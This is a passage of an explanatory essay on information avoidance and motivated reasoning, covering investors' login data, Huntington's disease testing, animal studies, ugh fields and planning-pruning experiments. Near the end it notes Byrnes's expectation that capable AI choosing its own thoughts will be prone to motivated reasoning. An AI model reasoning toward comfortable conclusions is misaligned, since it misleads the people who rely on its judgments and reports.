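The rodents' jumping faded, but anxiety disorders in people often don't, so Moutoussis and colleagues think that something else must maintain them. They suggest that some people treat a harmless outcome as a near miss. A woman who fears that others will mock her clothes might go into a coffee shop, feel anxious, and conclude that she only just escaped humiliation. A visit on which nothing bad happened would then make her more afraid. Gamblers make the opposite mistake when they need a six, roll a five, and feel that they nearly won. This explanation of anxiety is still a hypothesis, and Moutoussis and colleagues propose experiments that could test it.

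Some people may also avoid a risk because the bad outcome matters more to them. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023), about 370 people chose 200 times between two options. One paid more often but sometimes produced a scream, and the other never produced one. People who felt more anxious during the task chose the safe option slightly more often and earned less, and the same weak relationship appeared in a second group of about 630. In a learning model fitted to the choices, the effect came from more anxious people giving the scream more weight relative to the money. Teaching these people the exact odds might not change their choices much, because they may already know the odds and still prefer the safe option.

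## Information avoidance in people and animals

People leave a lot of free information unread because they don't know about it or have other things to do. In *Information Avoidance*, a review of work in economics and psychology, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) therefore count a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and would turn it down even if it were free. The second condition is needed because someone who skips an expensive medical test may want to avoid the result, the bill, or both.

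A person may turn down free information for reasons other than fear of bad news. She may have no use for it, or she may dislike any uncertain news, as a robot with a concave reward for its beliefs would. Standard models of hope and dread predict that whether someone dislikes information doesn't depend on what she already believes. Golman and colleagues report that Eliaz and Spiegler objected to this in 2006, because people seem to avoid information more when they suspect the worst. The most useful studies therefore compare people who expect good news with people who expect bad news.

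### Investors who stop checking

An investor who hears that the market has fallen can guess that her portfolio has fallen too, but she has to log in to find out by how much. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) argues that she will log in less often than after a rise, because definite bad news hurts more than suspected bad news.

In their model, the public news suggests that her portfolio has changed by p. She can look up the exact figure now or learn it later. Looking now increases the effect of the news on her by a fraction α. If she doesn't look, she gets used to the news more slowly, and a share θ of it still affects her when the figure arrives. For an investor who weighs gains and losses evenly, looking now changes her total wellbeing by

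$$(\alpha - \theta)\,p.$$

With α = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, an investor who expects to be up by 5 per cent gains 1.5 units by looking, and one who expects to be down by 5 per cent loses 1.5. If θ were larger than α, investors would instead look sooner after bad news, to get used to it, so the model does not always predict an ostrich effect.

Karlsson and colleagues tested for the effect using daily login totals from Sweden's public pension system, in which people choose funds for part of their pension, and from the American investment company Vanguard. The Swedish data covered January 2002 to October 2004, and the Vanguard data covered January 2006 to June 2008. The researchers compared each day's stock index with its average over the previous four days, and adjusted for the day of the week, trading volume, and either a time trend or the previous day's logins.

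| | Sweden | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 9,761 look-ups | 416,916 logins |
| Extra for each additional 1 per cent rise in the index | 120 to 140 | 18,000 to 23,000 |
| As a share of the average | just over 1 per cent | about 4 to 6 per cent |

The Swedish result is weaker. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level in one of the two main analyses, though it was much clearer in the other.

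Logging in takes the same few moments in any market, so the effort can't explain the difference. The usefulness of the information doesn't easily explain it either, because someone looking for a chance to trade should check after large falls as well as large rises. Karlsson and colleagues also considered whether the press might cover rising markets more, but knew of no evidence that it does. The Swedish data count against the explanation that people log in to buy shares and so push prices up. Look-ups were still correlated with the index after adjusting for trading (0.35), while trading was hardly correlated with it after adjusting for look-ups (0.04).

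*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) followed a large panel of individual accounts through 2007 and 2008. Unlike daily totals, these records show which investors stopped looking. Logins fell by 9.5 per cent after market declines. Golman and colleagues add that investors who avoided looking in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, even though the market was very different, and that those with larger holdings were more likely to avoid looking. This study is a stronger test than the earlier one, but it isn't an independent replication because Loewenstein and Seppi worked on both.

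The effect has two exceptions. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, investors did log in after extreme falls, when they could be sure of bad news but also had more reason to trade or to be curious. Investors who held only bonds were much more likely to log in when the stock market was down. General excitement about rising markets would have affected stockholders and bondholders alike, so the bondholders' behaviour suggests that people respond to what they expect to see in their own accounts.

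Still, the same difference in logins would appear if people enjoyed looking at gains and didn't mind looking at losses. Weekend logins suggest that enjoyment explains at least part of the difference. The market is closed, so only an investor's first login of the weekend can reveal anything new. Golman and colleagues report that the ostrich pattern was even stronger for the later logins, when investors already knew the figure. These investors were choosing how much attention to give to something they knew, rather than whether to learn it.

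### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, is the clearest case of people declining useful information about their own condition. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to detect the mutation.

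Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, analysed data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington disease. None of them had taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. Over the next ten years about 7 per cent took the test, and only about 5 per cent took it before they showed any signs of the disease.

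Cost seems to explain little of people's reluctance to take the test. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the whole process might cost twice that. When Oster and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for not taking the test, only 20 per cent said the expense was important and 8 per cent said the time was, while 60 per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. In Canada, where people had less reason to fear losing their insurance, the rate of testing before symptoms was 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the United States.

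The information was useful for planning. People who knew they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, after adjustment for age, sex and education. They were also more likely to make major changes to their finances and leisure. Untested people mostly behaved like those who knew they didn't have the mutation, even when their symptoms put their risk above 90 per cent.

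Their beliefs were similarly optimistic. Doctors examined the participants regularly but didn't tell them the results. Untested people with unmistakable signs of the disease estimated their chance of having the mutation at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent said there was no chance. Across the whole sample, people's estimates rose only from about 40 per cent to just over 50 per cent as the actual risk approached certainty.

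Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people hold beliefs that make the future pleasant to think about. An untested person can believe that she is healthy, but a positive test would make that impossible. Let p be her actual risk, and count a healthy life with the right decisions as 1. Let Ω be what she loses by living as if healthy when she is ill, δ the weight she gives to looking forward, and C the cost of the test. If she would otherwise live as if healthy, the test is worth

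$$p(\Omega - \delta) - C.$$

She gains pΩ from better decisions and loses pδ in hope. Suppose Ω is 0.5 and C is 0.04. If she gave no weight to looking forward (δ = 0), she would take the test once her risk exceeded 8 per cent. With δ = 0.4, she would wait until her risk exceeded 40 per cent, and with δ at 0.5 or more, she would never take the test.

The model predicts that people will test more as their risk increases, which is what Oster and colleagues found. New or worsening symptoms often prompted a test. Investors do the opposite after an ordinary fall in the market. People who had reached later middle age without symptoms had the most reason to expect good news, but they were no keener to take the test. So the Huntington's data show that people decline useful information about themselves, but not that they decline it more when it is more likely to be bad.

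Results for other illnesses are mixed. Oster and colleagues cite a study of testing for a mutation that causes breast cancer, in which people at 50 per cent risk were more likely to take the test than people at 25 per cent. Golman and colleagues cite research in which women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or fading.

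People are willing to test for Huntington's once they have no hope left to protect, which fits the optimism model better than a general dislike of bad news does. Among participants who acknowledged that they had symptoms, 30 per cent had taken the test, and in another dataset 75 per cent of people who noticed symptoms before testing went on to confirm them. But a positive result can also serve as proof in a claim for disability benefits, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

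The optimism may also have a medical cause. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* suggests that people with the disease may be less aware of their own symptoms. Oster and colleagues address a similar worry, that the disease might simply confuse people. They argue that confusion shouldn't make estimates consistently too low, and that even people with mild signs fail to update their estimates. The first argument doesn't rule out impaired awareness, which would make estimates consistently too low. They adjusted the objective risk for the chance that someone fails to notice symptoms, but they based this adjustment on people who already knew they had the mutation and were probably watching for signs. Impaired awareness could therefore explain part of the optimism, but it could hardly explain the low rate of testing among people without symptoms.

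Oster and colleagues call the decision not to test privately optimal, but people may be wrong about what uncertainty will do to them. Golman and colleagues describe a 2009 study of patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation. Patients whose operation was permanent became happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Patients whose operation might later be reversed started out slightly happier but became steadily less happy. These patients hadn't chosen their uncertainty, but the result suggests that not knowing can prevent people from adapting.

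In "Prevalence and Predictors of Medical Information Avoidance" (2025), a meta-analysis of 92 studies, Konstantin Offer and colleagues estimated that nearly one person in three avoids medical information or would be likely to. The rates were highest for Alzheimer's and Huntington's, at around 40 per cent. The share of people at risk of Huntington's who never test is far higher. The estimate is lower partly because the meta-analysis counts intentions as well as behaviour, and Oster and colleagues note that people accept hypothetical tests considerably more often than real ones.

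### Paying not to know

An experiment can rule out cost as the reason people avoid information by making them pay to avoid it. Golman and colleagues describe one in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for type 1, and 16 per cent did so to avoid the result for type 2, which most of them considered more serious. Everyone who avoided the first result also avoided the second. The tests differed mainly in how bad the news could be, so this is good evidence that people avoid bad news in particular, though most weren't willing to give up $10 to do so.

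Without such a design, researchers can easily overestimate how much people avoid information out of fear. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, which Golman and colleagues also cite, 18 per cent of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Only 23 per cent of these people said they were afraid of it, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested. People are also more likely to want information they can use. In another study, 33 to 47 per cent of people wanted a genetic test for a disease with no treatment, and 80 to 93 per cent wanted one if a treatment existed.

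In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave participants partial feedback on either their performance on an IQ test or how fellow participants had rated their looks. Participants could then choose whether to learn the full result. Golman and colleagues report that people whose feedback was worse than they expected were less likely to want the full result, and some paid to avoid it. In a neutral version of the task, where the information had nothing to do with the participants' qualities, whether the feedback was good or bad made no difference to how much people wanted to know.

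Of the human studies discussed so far, this one comes closest to isolating avoidance of bad news about oneself. The payments rule out cost as an explanation, and the neutral version makes inattention or boredom unlikely. However, the participants had little use for the result, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have turned down information that could help them.

Eil and Rao also found that people adjusted their beliefs less reliably after bad feedback than after good feedback, but this second finding has held up less well. Alexander Coutts compared how people update their beliefs about their own qualities, money, and neutral facts, and found no difference between neutral facts and the other two. This is evidence against the idea that people process bad news about themselves in a special way, but it doesn't show whether they avoid receiving it.

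People can also obscure information about themselves before they receive it. In an experiment by Berglas and Jones (1978), which Golman and colleagues describe, some participants took a test with unsolvable questions and were then told they had done well. Before a second test, they could choose between a drug that would supposedly improve their performance and one that would supposedly impair it. They chose the impairing drug more often than participants whose first test had been solvable. If they then failed, they could blame the drug, so the failure would be weak evidence about their ability. A robot that smeared grease on its gauge before reading it would be doing something similar.

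Golman and colleagues list many possible motives for avoidance, and most of them go beyond a simple fear of bad news:

| Motive | Example in the review |
|---|---|
| Anxiety | Cancer patients avoid details of their prognosis so as to keep hoping |
| Disappointment | People dislike falling short of their expectations more than they enjoy exceeding them |
| Regret | New car owners read more advertisements for their own model than for those they rejected |
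| Conflict with existing beliefs | Managers ask for more arguments in favour of a decision they have already made |
| Investment in a belief | Someone who has given years to a religion avoids challenges to it |
| Managing oneself | A speaker doesn't watch a recording of an earlier talk, to protect her confidence |
| Managing others | A union leader doesn't ask members what offer they would accept, so as to bargain harder |

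Several of these motives could produce the same behaviour. A person at risk of Huntington's might decline the test to avoid anxiety, protect her optimism, or keep up her motivation at work. The motive matters because each one would need a different remedy. A treatment would make an anxious patient more willing to take a test, but it wouldn't persuade the union leader to ask the members.

### Animals that pay for information

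In the best-known experiments, animals sought information even when it could be bad news. If learning from reward generally taught animals to avoid bad news, that avoidance should be easy to observe. Gershman describes an experiment, published by Kendall in 1974, in which pigeons chose between two options. The first always led to food, after a white light. The second led to food only half the time, and a coloured light signalled the outcome in advance, green for food and red for none. The pigeons preferred the second option, although it gave them half as much food. When the colours no longer predicted the outcome, they strongly preferred the first.

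A reward that depends only on what the pigeon believes about the coming food can't explain this choice, because the white light makes the pigeon certain of food every time and no light can do better. The pigeon must be responding to something else, perhaps the change in its expectations. Suppose that food is worth 1. After choosing the uncertain option, the pigeon expects 0.5, so the green light is a pleasant surprise of +0.5 and the red light an unpleasant one of −0.5. The average surprise is zero, the same as for the white light, which is no surprise at all.

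The uncertain option can therefore be attractive only if the pigeon gives good surprises more weight than bad ones. If it ignored the bad ones, it would gain 0.25 units of pleasant surprise per choice and give up 0.5 units of food, so it would have to value surprise more than twice as much as food to prefer this option. Gershman's own explanation is that the delay before the food makes the pigeons underestimate its value, and he notes that the preference appears mainly when the delay is long.

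On this account, the pigeons and the investors may be more alike than they seem, because both are drawn to good news. An investor can wait to look until a day when good news is likely, but a pigeon can't see the green light without risking the red one. The experiment shows that pigeons will put up with bad news even when it means giving up a lot, but it is less clear that they want the bad news itself.

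Monkeys also prefer to know in advance what reward they will get. In "Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards" (2009), Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let two monkeys choose between coloured targets. One target was followed by a symbol that indicated whether the monkey would soon get a large or a small drink of water, and the other by a symbol unrelated to the size of the drink. The monkeys learned to prefer the informative target, although their choice had no effect on the amount of water.

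The researchers also recorded from dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists think signal prediction errors. Gershman reports that these neurons became more active when a monkey saw that information was coming and less active when it saw that none was coming. The size of the difference predicted how strongly the monkey preferred information. This suggests that the brain treats information somewhat like a reward, though the recordings don't show that the neurons caused the preference.

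The monkeys gave up nothing to get the information and could not use it, so neither a sacrifice nor a practical benefit can explain their choice. But in both animal experiments the information was about food or water, and the worst possible news was that little or none was coming. Neither experiment tested how animals respond to news about their own faults or about something painful. Golman and colleagues mention that animals may also avoid information, but they cite only one 1973 study.

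People also pay for information they can't use. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter (2010), which Golman and colleagues describe, participants made a choice without knowing which of several situations they were in. The same choice was best in every situation, yet people paid to learn which one they were in. Golman and colleagues consider this a problem for theories based on risk aversion or disappointment, which predict much more avoidance than researchers observe.

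### Good prospects and bad ones

Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot brought these two lines of research together in "Valuation of Knowledge and Ignorance in Mesolimbic Reward Circuitry" (2018). Participants faced lotteries in which they could gain or lose money, and they chose whether to learn the outcome. Knowing the outcome could not change it. They chose to learn it more often when they expected a good outcome than when they expected a bad one. Depending on what they expected, they were also willing to pay to learn the outcome or to remain ignorant of it.

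Brain scans showed a similar difference. Activity in the dopamine-rich reward circuit increased with the chance to learn about a good outcome, but not with the chance to learn about a bad one. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the chance of gaining knowledge whether the news was likely to be good or bad. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that people have a general preference for knowledge, which becomes stronger or weaker depending on what they expect to learn.

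This would explain why the same person might pay to learn a useless fact and also pay to avoid a medical result. It also fits the results from the monkeys, which could look forward to water in every trial. It fits the Huntington's data less well, because people's interest in the test didn't rise as good news became more likely. A lottery result also matters much less than a fatal disease and tells people nothing about themselves. The experiment therefore supports a general effect of expected good or bad news, but doesn't show how strong that effect is for information about one's own state.

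People may also be more likely to avoid information when they have something else to think about. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people could find out in advance whether they would receive electric shocks. More of them chose not to know when they could distract themselves with a quiz, apparently because it helped them stop thinking about the shocks.

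## Avoidance within thought: attention, planning and belief

The people who used a quiz to keep their minds off electric shocks were controlling what they thought about. Thoughts have consequences, as movements do. One line of thought may lead to a solution and another to a bad mood. If the brain reinforces thoughts by their results, people should learn to avoid thinking about some subjects even when they already have all the relevant information. A robot would do the same if it saw the fault on its gauge and then planned the job as though it had not.

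### Ugh fields

An "ugh field" is a subject that someone has learned to flinch from. Roko Mijic described the idea in 2010 and credited it to Anna Salamon and Jennifer Rodriguez-Müller. His example is a person who gets into trouble a few times for not answering official letters. At first only the penalty hurts. Then opening a letter starts to hurt, later the sight of the envelope, and eventually the thought of the post. By then, the person turns to a computer game or comfort food before considering a bill, so they never decide what to do about it.

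Mijic suggested that the pain moves backwards through temporal difference learning, which learns from prediction errors as the actor-critic update does. Suppose a fine costs 10, and the person's estimate for each step moves all the way to the value of the next step. The first fine gives an open letter a value of −10, the second gives the envelope that value, and the third gives it to the thought. After that, switching from the thought to something worth 0 produces a prediction error of +10. This error reinforces the switch in the same way as a rodent's jump away from a shock, even though the bill is still unpaid.

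An accurate critic would correct this. If paying on time costs only 2, a thought that reliably leads to payment should have a value of −2. But the person has to stay with the thought long enough to pay, and the flinch prevents that, much as in the hot stove effect. The idea rests mostly on introspection, though, and avoided thoughts can't be observed directly.

### Lions and tax files

It isn't obvious why the same process doesn't blind people to danger. Scott Alexander (2022) discusses this problem in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who is mauled on a trip to see lions should become less likely to plan such trips, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant. If pleasure and pain trained the visual cortex directly, it would learn not to recognise lions, and the person would fail to avoid the next one. Alexander concludes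 that the brain must train perception in some other way.

Some acts fall between perception and behaviour. Most people who saw a big yellowish blob in the corner of their eye would probably turn their head, a movement whose purpose is to find out whether there is a lion. Yet many put off opening their budgeting program when they suspect they are behind on their taxes. Alexander speculates that the brain handles a task as new as taxes partly with regions that pleasure and pain can train. If pleasure and pain could train all the regions involved, people could teach themselves that their taxes were done, and no letter would convince them otherwise. Even if only 5 per cent could be trained, people might learn not to check whether they were behind.

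He explains *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to believe what is comfortable, in the same way. Reward could influence any of the many small choices involved in judging whether a political programme worked, such as which sources to read and how far to revise one's opinion after each unwelcome fact.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander quotes a commenter called Fox, who objects that reinforcement learning compares the available actions given the current state. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and it doesn't matter that both are worse than a day without lions. Reward could therefore train a visual system to recognise lions, because an agent that recognises them gets more reward in total.

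Fox adds that this becomes harder when the agent can't observe the whole state, because it then has to compare actions given its belief. The comparison works properly only if the belief is the one Bayes' rule would give. The yellow blob example shows why. Suppose the blob has a 5 per cent chance of being a lion, and the penalty is 5 for running from a lion and 100 for ignoring one. The average penalty is then 0.25 if the agent turns to look and 5 if it doesn't.

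An agent that updates correctly and intends to turn lowers its estimate to −0.25 when the blob appears. If it turns, the estimate probably rises by 0.25 but may fall by 4.75, so the average error is zero. If it decides not to turn, the estimate falls by 4.75 immediately, which discourages this choice. But an agent that ignores the blob until it is certain still has an estimate of 0. If it turns now, its average error is −0.25, but if it doesn't, it has no error until a lion arrives. Looking punishes only an agent that hasn't already taken its suspicion into account, as with the overconfident robot and its gauge.

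Fox thinks people leave tax letters unopened mainly because they dislike them, and partly because they underestimate how likely and how costly bad news is. The dislike resembles the robot's 7-point penalty, and the underestimation resembles its overconfidence. Fox also compares the brain to an organisation that can't always tell the person who reports a problem from the person who caused it, and so discourages both until it learns the difference.

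Alexander replies with an example from his own diet. Walking through a friend's kitchen, he looked for brownies at the edge of the counter but avoided looking at the part where they were most likely to be. He thinks this shows that parts of his brain don't update like perfect Bayesians. That may be true, but he also expected to eat any brownies he saw, so he had the same reason not to look as the smoker who didn't trust her later self.

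Alexander's second example is harder to answer. Suppose someone buys Bitcoin and checks the price daily, but never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and no later gain or loss corrects a misreading. If pleasure trained vision, this person should gradually start seeing green arrows on bad days. Alexander allows that vision might still depend on reward at a more general level, because a change that turned red arrows green would damage the rest of what the person sees. The investors who logged in less often after the market fell behaved as he would expect, since staying away from the figures is much easier than learning to misread them.

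Another commenter suggests that visual attention has its own reward signal. The inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, seems to receive a burst of dopamine when something frightening or exciting happens, so noticing a lion would be rewarding for that area. Opening an email depends on high-level decision-making, which responds to how well life is going. This would explain why people look at a lion but avoid opening an email. The commenter presents this as their current understanding of the anatomy, and other readers disputed it.

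### Voluntary and involuntary attention

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes developed a fuller account in "Valence & Beliefs" (2023). He describes the brain as having a model of the world and a system that selects thoughts. The model learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors, whether or not the correction is welcome. Someone who opens an empty wallet hoping to find cash still learns that it is empty. The selection system uses *valence*, a running signal of how good or bad the current thought seems. The brain keeps and develops thoughts with positive valence and replaces those with negative valence.

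In this account, a person's wishes can't change her model directly, but they can influence what it learns from. For example, a person who wants to believe that socialists are violent can read about violent socialists, spend time with people who dislike socialists, and pay little attention to the peaceful ones. Her model then learns normally from a biased sample.

The account also explains why people find it hard to look for flaws in their own plans. Someone working out how to open a coconut keeps an open coconut in mind, and the positive valence of that image keeps the search going. Someone asking how a new product might fail has to keep its failure in mind, which gives every step of the search negative valence. Byrnes treats the contributions to a thought's valence as roughly additive. If imagining the failure counts −5 and the prospect of a better product counts +3, the total is −2 and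 the designer soon thinks about something else. Taking pride in finding flaws could add another 3, which would make the total positive and keep the search going. Some companies use a separate "red team" whose members want the plan to fail, so imagining its failure has positive valence for them.

People still worry, even though worrying thoughts are unpleasant. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may picture an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, without wanting any of them to be true. Byrnes explains this through *involuntary attention*, which reward doesn't control. A bad itch makes it almost impossible to think of anything else. If a thought about the itch is unpleasant, the brain drops it, but the next thought has to be about the itch too. Anxiety works similarly. In a 2026 update, Byrnes compares it to the reflex that turns a person's head towards a loud noise, except that intense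 anxiety triggers the reflex repeatedly, perhaps several times a second.

The two kinds of attention can therefore lead to opposite responses to the same bad news. If the unpaid bill doesn't trigger alarm, its negative valence leads the person to think about something else. If it does, the person may spend the night thinking about it, dropping one unpleasant thought after another but staying on the subject. The bill may go unpaid either way. A weakness of this account is that it can explain either outcome afterwards, but can't predict which will occur without an advance estimate of how much alarm the subject causes, for instance from a measure of bodily arousal.

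The post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* attributes motivated reasoning to a conflict between an old short-range planner in humans and a much newer long-range one, and says evolution hasn't had time to remove the conflict. For example, late at night the short-range planner favors continuing a computer game and tries out thoughts until one satisfies the long-range planner, such as the thought that this isn't a natural stopping point. Byrnes replies in a comment that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because any system that searches for thoughts that seem good will discover the strategy of avoiding unpleasant ones.

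The post predicts that motivated reasoning is recent and mostly human, while Byrnes expects it wherever brains choose thoughts by valence. Evidence from other mammals could help decide between these views, but Byrnes asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse was doing it. Another commenter objects that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets without any obvious short-term gain, unless the belief is pleasant in itself. Byrnes thinks that any capable AI that chooses its own thoughts will also be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. A later section describes experiments on language models.

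### Stopping at a loss

Experiments on planning show more directly how unpleasant outcomes affect thought. A person planning several moves ahead faces a branching tree of possibilities and usually can't examine all of it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people *prune* this tree, meaning that they stop following a branch when they come to a large loss.

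Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, always the same ones. The volunteers first practised until they could reach a target in a set number of moves in nine out of ten attempts. Each move was then given a fixed payoff of +140 pence, +20, −20 or a large loss, which was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third. In each round, the volunteers started at a random box and had to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. With eight moves, there were 256 possible sequences. In half the rounds, they had to enter the last two to four moves together, without seeing any results in between.

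The size of the large loss determined whether pruning worsened people's results. In the 140 group, at least one of the best sequences always avoided large losses, so people could ignore everything after such a loss and still do as well as possible. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through a large loss to reach the gain of 140, and pruning worsened results most in the 70 group.

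Huys and colleagues modelled the choices with two probabilities of stopping. One, g_S, applies straight after a large loss, and the other, g_G, applies after any other payoff. A person who stops counts everything further along as zero. If a move earns R and leads to a position whose best continuation is worth Q′, its estimated value is

$$Q = R + (1-g)\,Q',$$

with g equal to g_S or g_G. Suppose one pair of moves loses 70 and then gains 140, and another gains 20 twice. The first pair is worth 70 and the second 40. With a g_S of 0.5 and a g_G of 0.2, a person values the first at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0 and the second at 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. She chooses the second and gives up 30.

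The volunteers' choices fitted this pattern. Estimated g_S was higher than estimated g_G for 40 of the 46, and a model without separate parameters explained the choices less well. When the tree was small, they could still go through a large loss to reach a larger gain, but they often missed the same opportunity deeper in a larger tree. They also lost more income in the groups where pruning was more expensive.

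Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, doesn't seem to fully explain this. For it to make someone ignore a gain of 140 that follows a loss of 100, the loss would have to feel like 240. Huys and colleagues found that people weighed the largest losses only about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, and they still found evidence of pruning after accounting for this.

Past rewards could also mislead people. One position usually led to the gain of 140, but moving there from the neighbouring position cost 20. With only one move left, people could not reach the gain and would have done better to move elsewhere and earn 20. They still chose the costly move about 40 per cent of the time. The best model, which included both pruning and this attraction to previously rewarded positions, matched 91 per cent of choices, compared with 77 per cent for a model that always looked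 ahead to the end.

### Reflex or economy

Huys and colleagues call pruning a *Pavlovian* response, meaning one that an event triggers automatically, even when responding does harm. For example, a pigeon may keep pecking at a light that signals food even though each peck cancels the food. Their main evidence is that the estimated tendency to prune didn't differ between people who lost money by pruning and people who lost nothing by it.

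Planning takes time, however, so it may be sensible to abandon a branch that is unlikely to lead to the best choice. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) describes a planner that treats each further step of thought as a way to gain information. It follows a branch only if the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the time spent. This extends the value of information to facts the agent already has in memory but hasn't yet used.

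Suppose the best plan so far is worth 20, and a second branch could turn out to be worth 40 or −40 with equal chances. Thinking it through is worth 10, because half the time it would improve the result by 20. If the branch also began with a loss of 50, it would be worth either −10 or −90. Neither beats 20, so thinking about the branch would be worth nothing, and even a planner with no dislike of unpleasant thoughts would stop considering it.

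If this explanation were right, people should prune less where large gains often lie behind losses, but Huys and colleagues found no such reduction. However, each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It provides stronger evidence that people prune even when it reduces their reward than that they do so regardless of how much reward they lose.

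*Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) later used the task to compare 40 people who had the disorder with 49 healthy people. Participants memorised the moves and their payoffs, which included a large loss of 70 points, and then had nine seconds to plan three to five moves. The people with the disorder had a stronger tendency to prune after large losses (a large difference, at 0.81 standard deviations), but they did not stop planning noticeably earlier when no large loss was involved. Across all participants, those who pruned more won fewer points.

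People with the disorder also remembered the moves less well, scoring 77 per cent on a test afterwards against 96 per cent for the others. The difference in pruning remained after Lavalley and colleagues adjusted for memory. They point out that pruning might weaken memory, since people who avoid large losses see those moves less often. The study can't show whether drug use increases pruning or people who prune are more likely to develop a drug problem.

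In one of two runs, participants breathed through a mask that made inhaling difficult and raised their anxiety. The added resistance had no overall effect on pruning, and people with the disorder pruned less with it than without it. Pruning should have increased if it were simply a flinch that anxiety strengthens. Byrnes's account of involuntary attention might explain why anxiety doesn't help people avoid unpleasant thoughts, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

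The connection with mood is also uncertain. Huys and colleagues found that healthy volunteers with a greater number of mild depressive symptoms pruned more after large losses, though pruning was not related to neuroticism, an established risk factor for depression. Lavalley and colleagues found no effect of depression or anxiety scores on pruning. One proposed mechanism involves serotonin, a brain chemical that may help inhibit behaviour in response to punishment. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* included no neurochemical measurements, so it could not test this directly.

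Unlike someone avoiding bad news, a planner who prunes has already seen the loss and misses what comes after it. In these experiments, what came after was often good, just as the relief of having paid a bill follows the unpleasantness of opening it.

### Wishes as evidence

A person can also follow a line of thought to the end and still reach the conclusion she prefers. In Hyland and Albarracin's model, which weighs the utility of a belief against a penalty for changing it, an agent with a prior p and an observation o chooses the new belief q that maximises

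$$U(q) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(o\mid s)\right] - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

U is the comfort that the belief provides, α is the weight on explaining the observation, and λ is the weight on the penalty. If the comfort of believing in a state s is u(s), multiplied by the probability the agent assigns to that state, the best belief is

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\; p(o\mid s)^{\alpha/\lambda}\; e^{u(s)/\lambda}.$$

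With no wishes and equal weights, the formula is Bayes' rule. A wish enters it as though it were another piece of evidence. The robot with the imprecise gauge starts out 80 per cent sure it is sound, and a bad reading should reduce its confidence to 40 per cent. If believing itself sound has a comfort of 1, and α and λ are both 1, it ends up 64 per cent confident. With λ at 10, it stays at about 79 per cent.

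Wishful thinking works only when the evidence is ambiguous. If an exact reading puts the probability that the machine is sound at zero, no finite wish can raise it. This may be why the Bitcoin owner can't misread an arrow but can still find reasons to think the price will recover.

Hyland and Albarracin simulated an agent choosing between two pieces of evidence. One supported the belief it wanted but would require it to change its mind a lot, while the other contradicted that belief but was closer to what it already thought. The agent chose the welcome evidence when λ was small and the unwelcome evidence when λ was above a certain value. When the welcome evidence was also closer to its existing belief, it chose that evidence at every λ. The model therefore predicts that a pessimist who hates changing her mind will prefer a gloomy article to a startlingly hopeful one, which a theory based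 only on comfort would not predict.

The agent in this simulation knows the content of each piece of evidence before it chooses. That may be realistic for someone picking a newspaper with a familiar slant, but a person who leaves a test result unopened doesn't know the result. Averaging the model's score over the possible readings of the exact gauge extends it to that case. With α and λ at 1 and no wishes, reading the gauge lowers the expected score by 0.50. If the agent also gets a comfort of 1 from believing itself sound, the drop is 0.57. Most of the reluctance therefore comes from the penalty for updating, which applies to good news too, and only a little from the wish. The score also leaves out the better decisions that the reading would allow.

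Hyland and Albarracin suggest presenting evidence in small steps, because the penalty for changing a belief grows disproportionately with the size of the change. Going from 80 to 40 per cent confidence in one step has a penalty of 0.38, while stopping at 60 per cent on the way reduces the total to 0.19. They haven't tested this on people, and a person who sees where the steps are leading might refuse to take the first one.

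### Belief as a decision

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that conscious beliefs result from unconscious decisions. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain or lose. Rigoli had already applied the approach to politics, as Rigoli (2021), in *Masters of suspicion*, describes. In the 2026 model, the mind first works out the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. It then calculates what accepting each hypothesis A would be worth, given the possible truths H:

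$$V(A) = \sum_H V(A,H)\,P(H\mid o).$$

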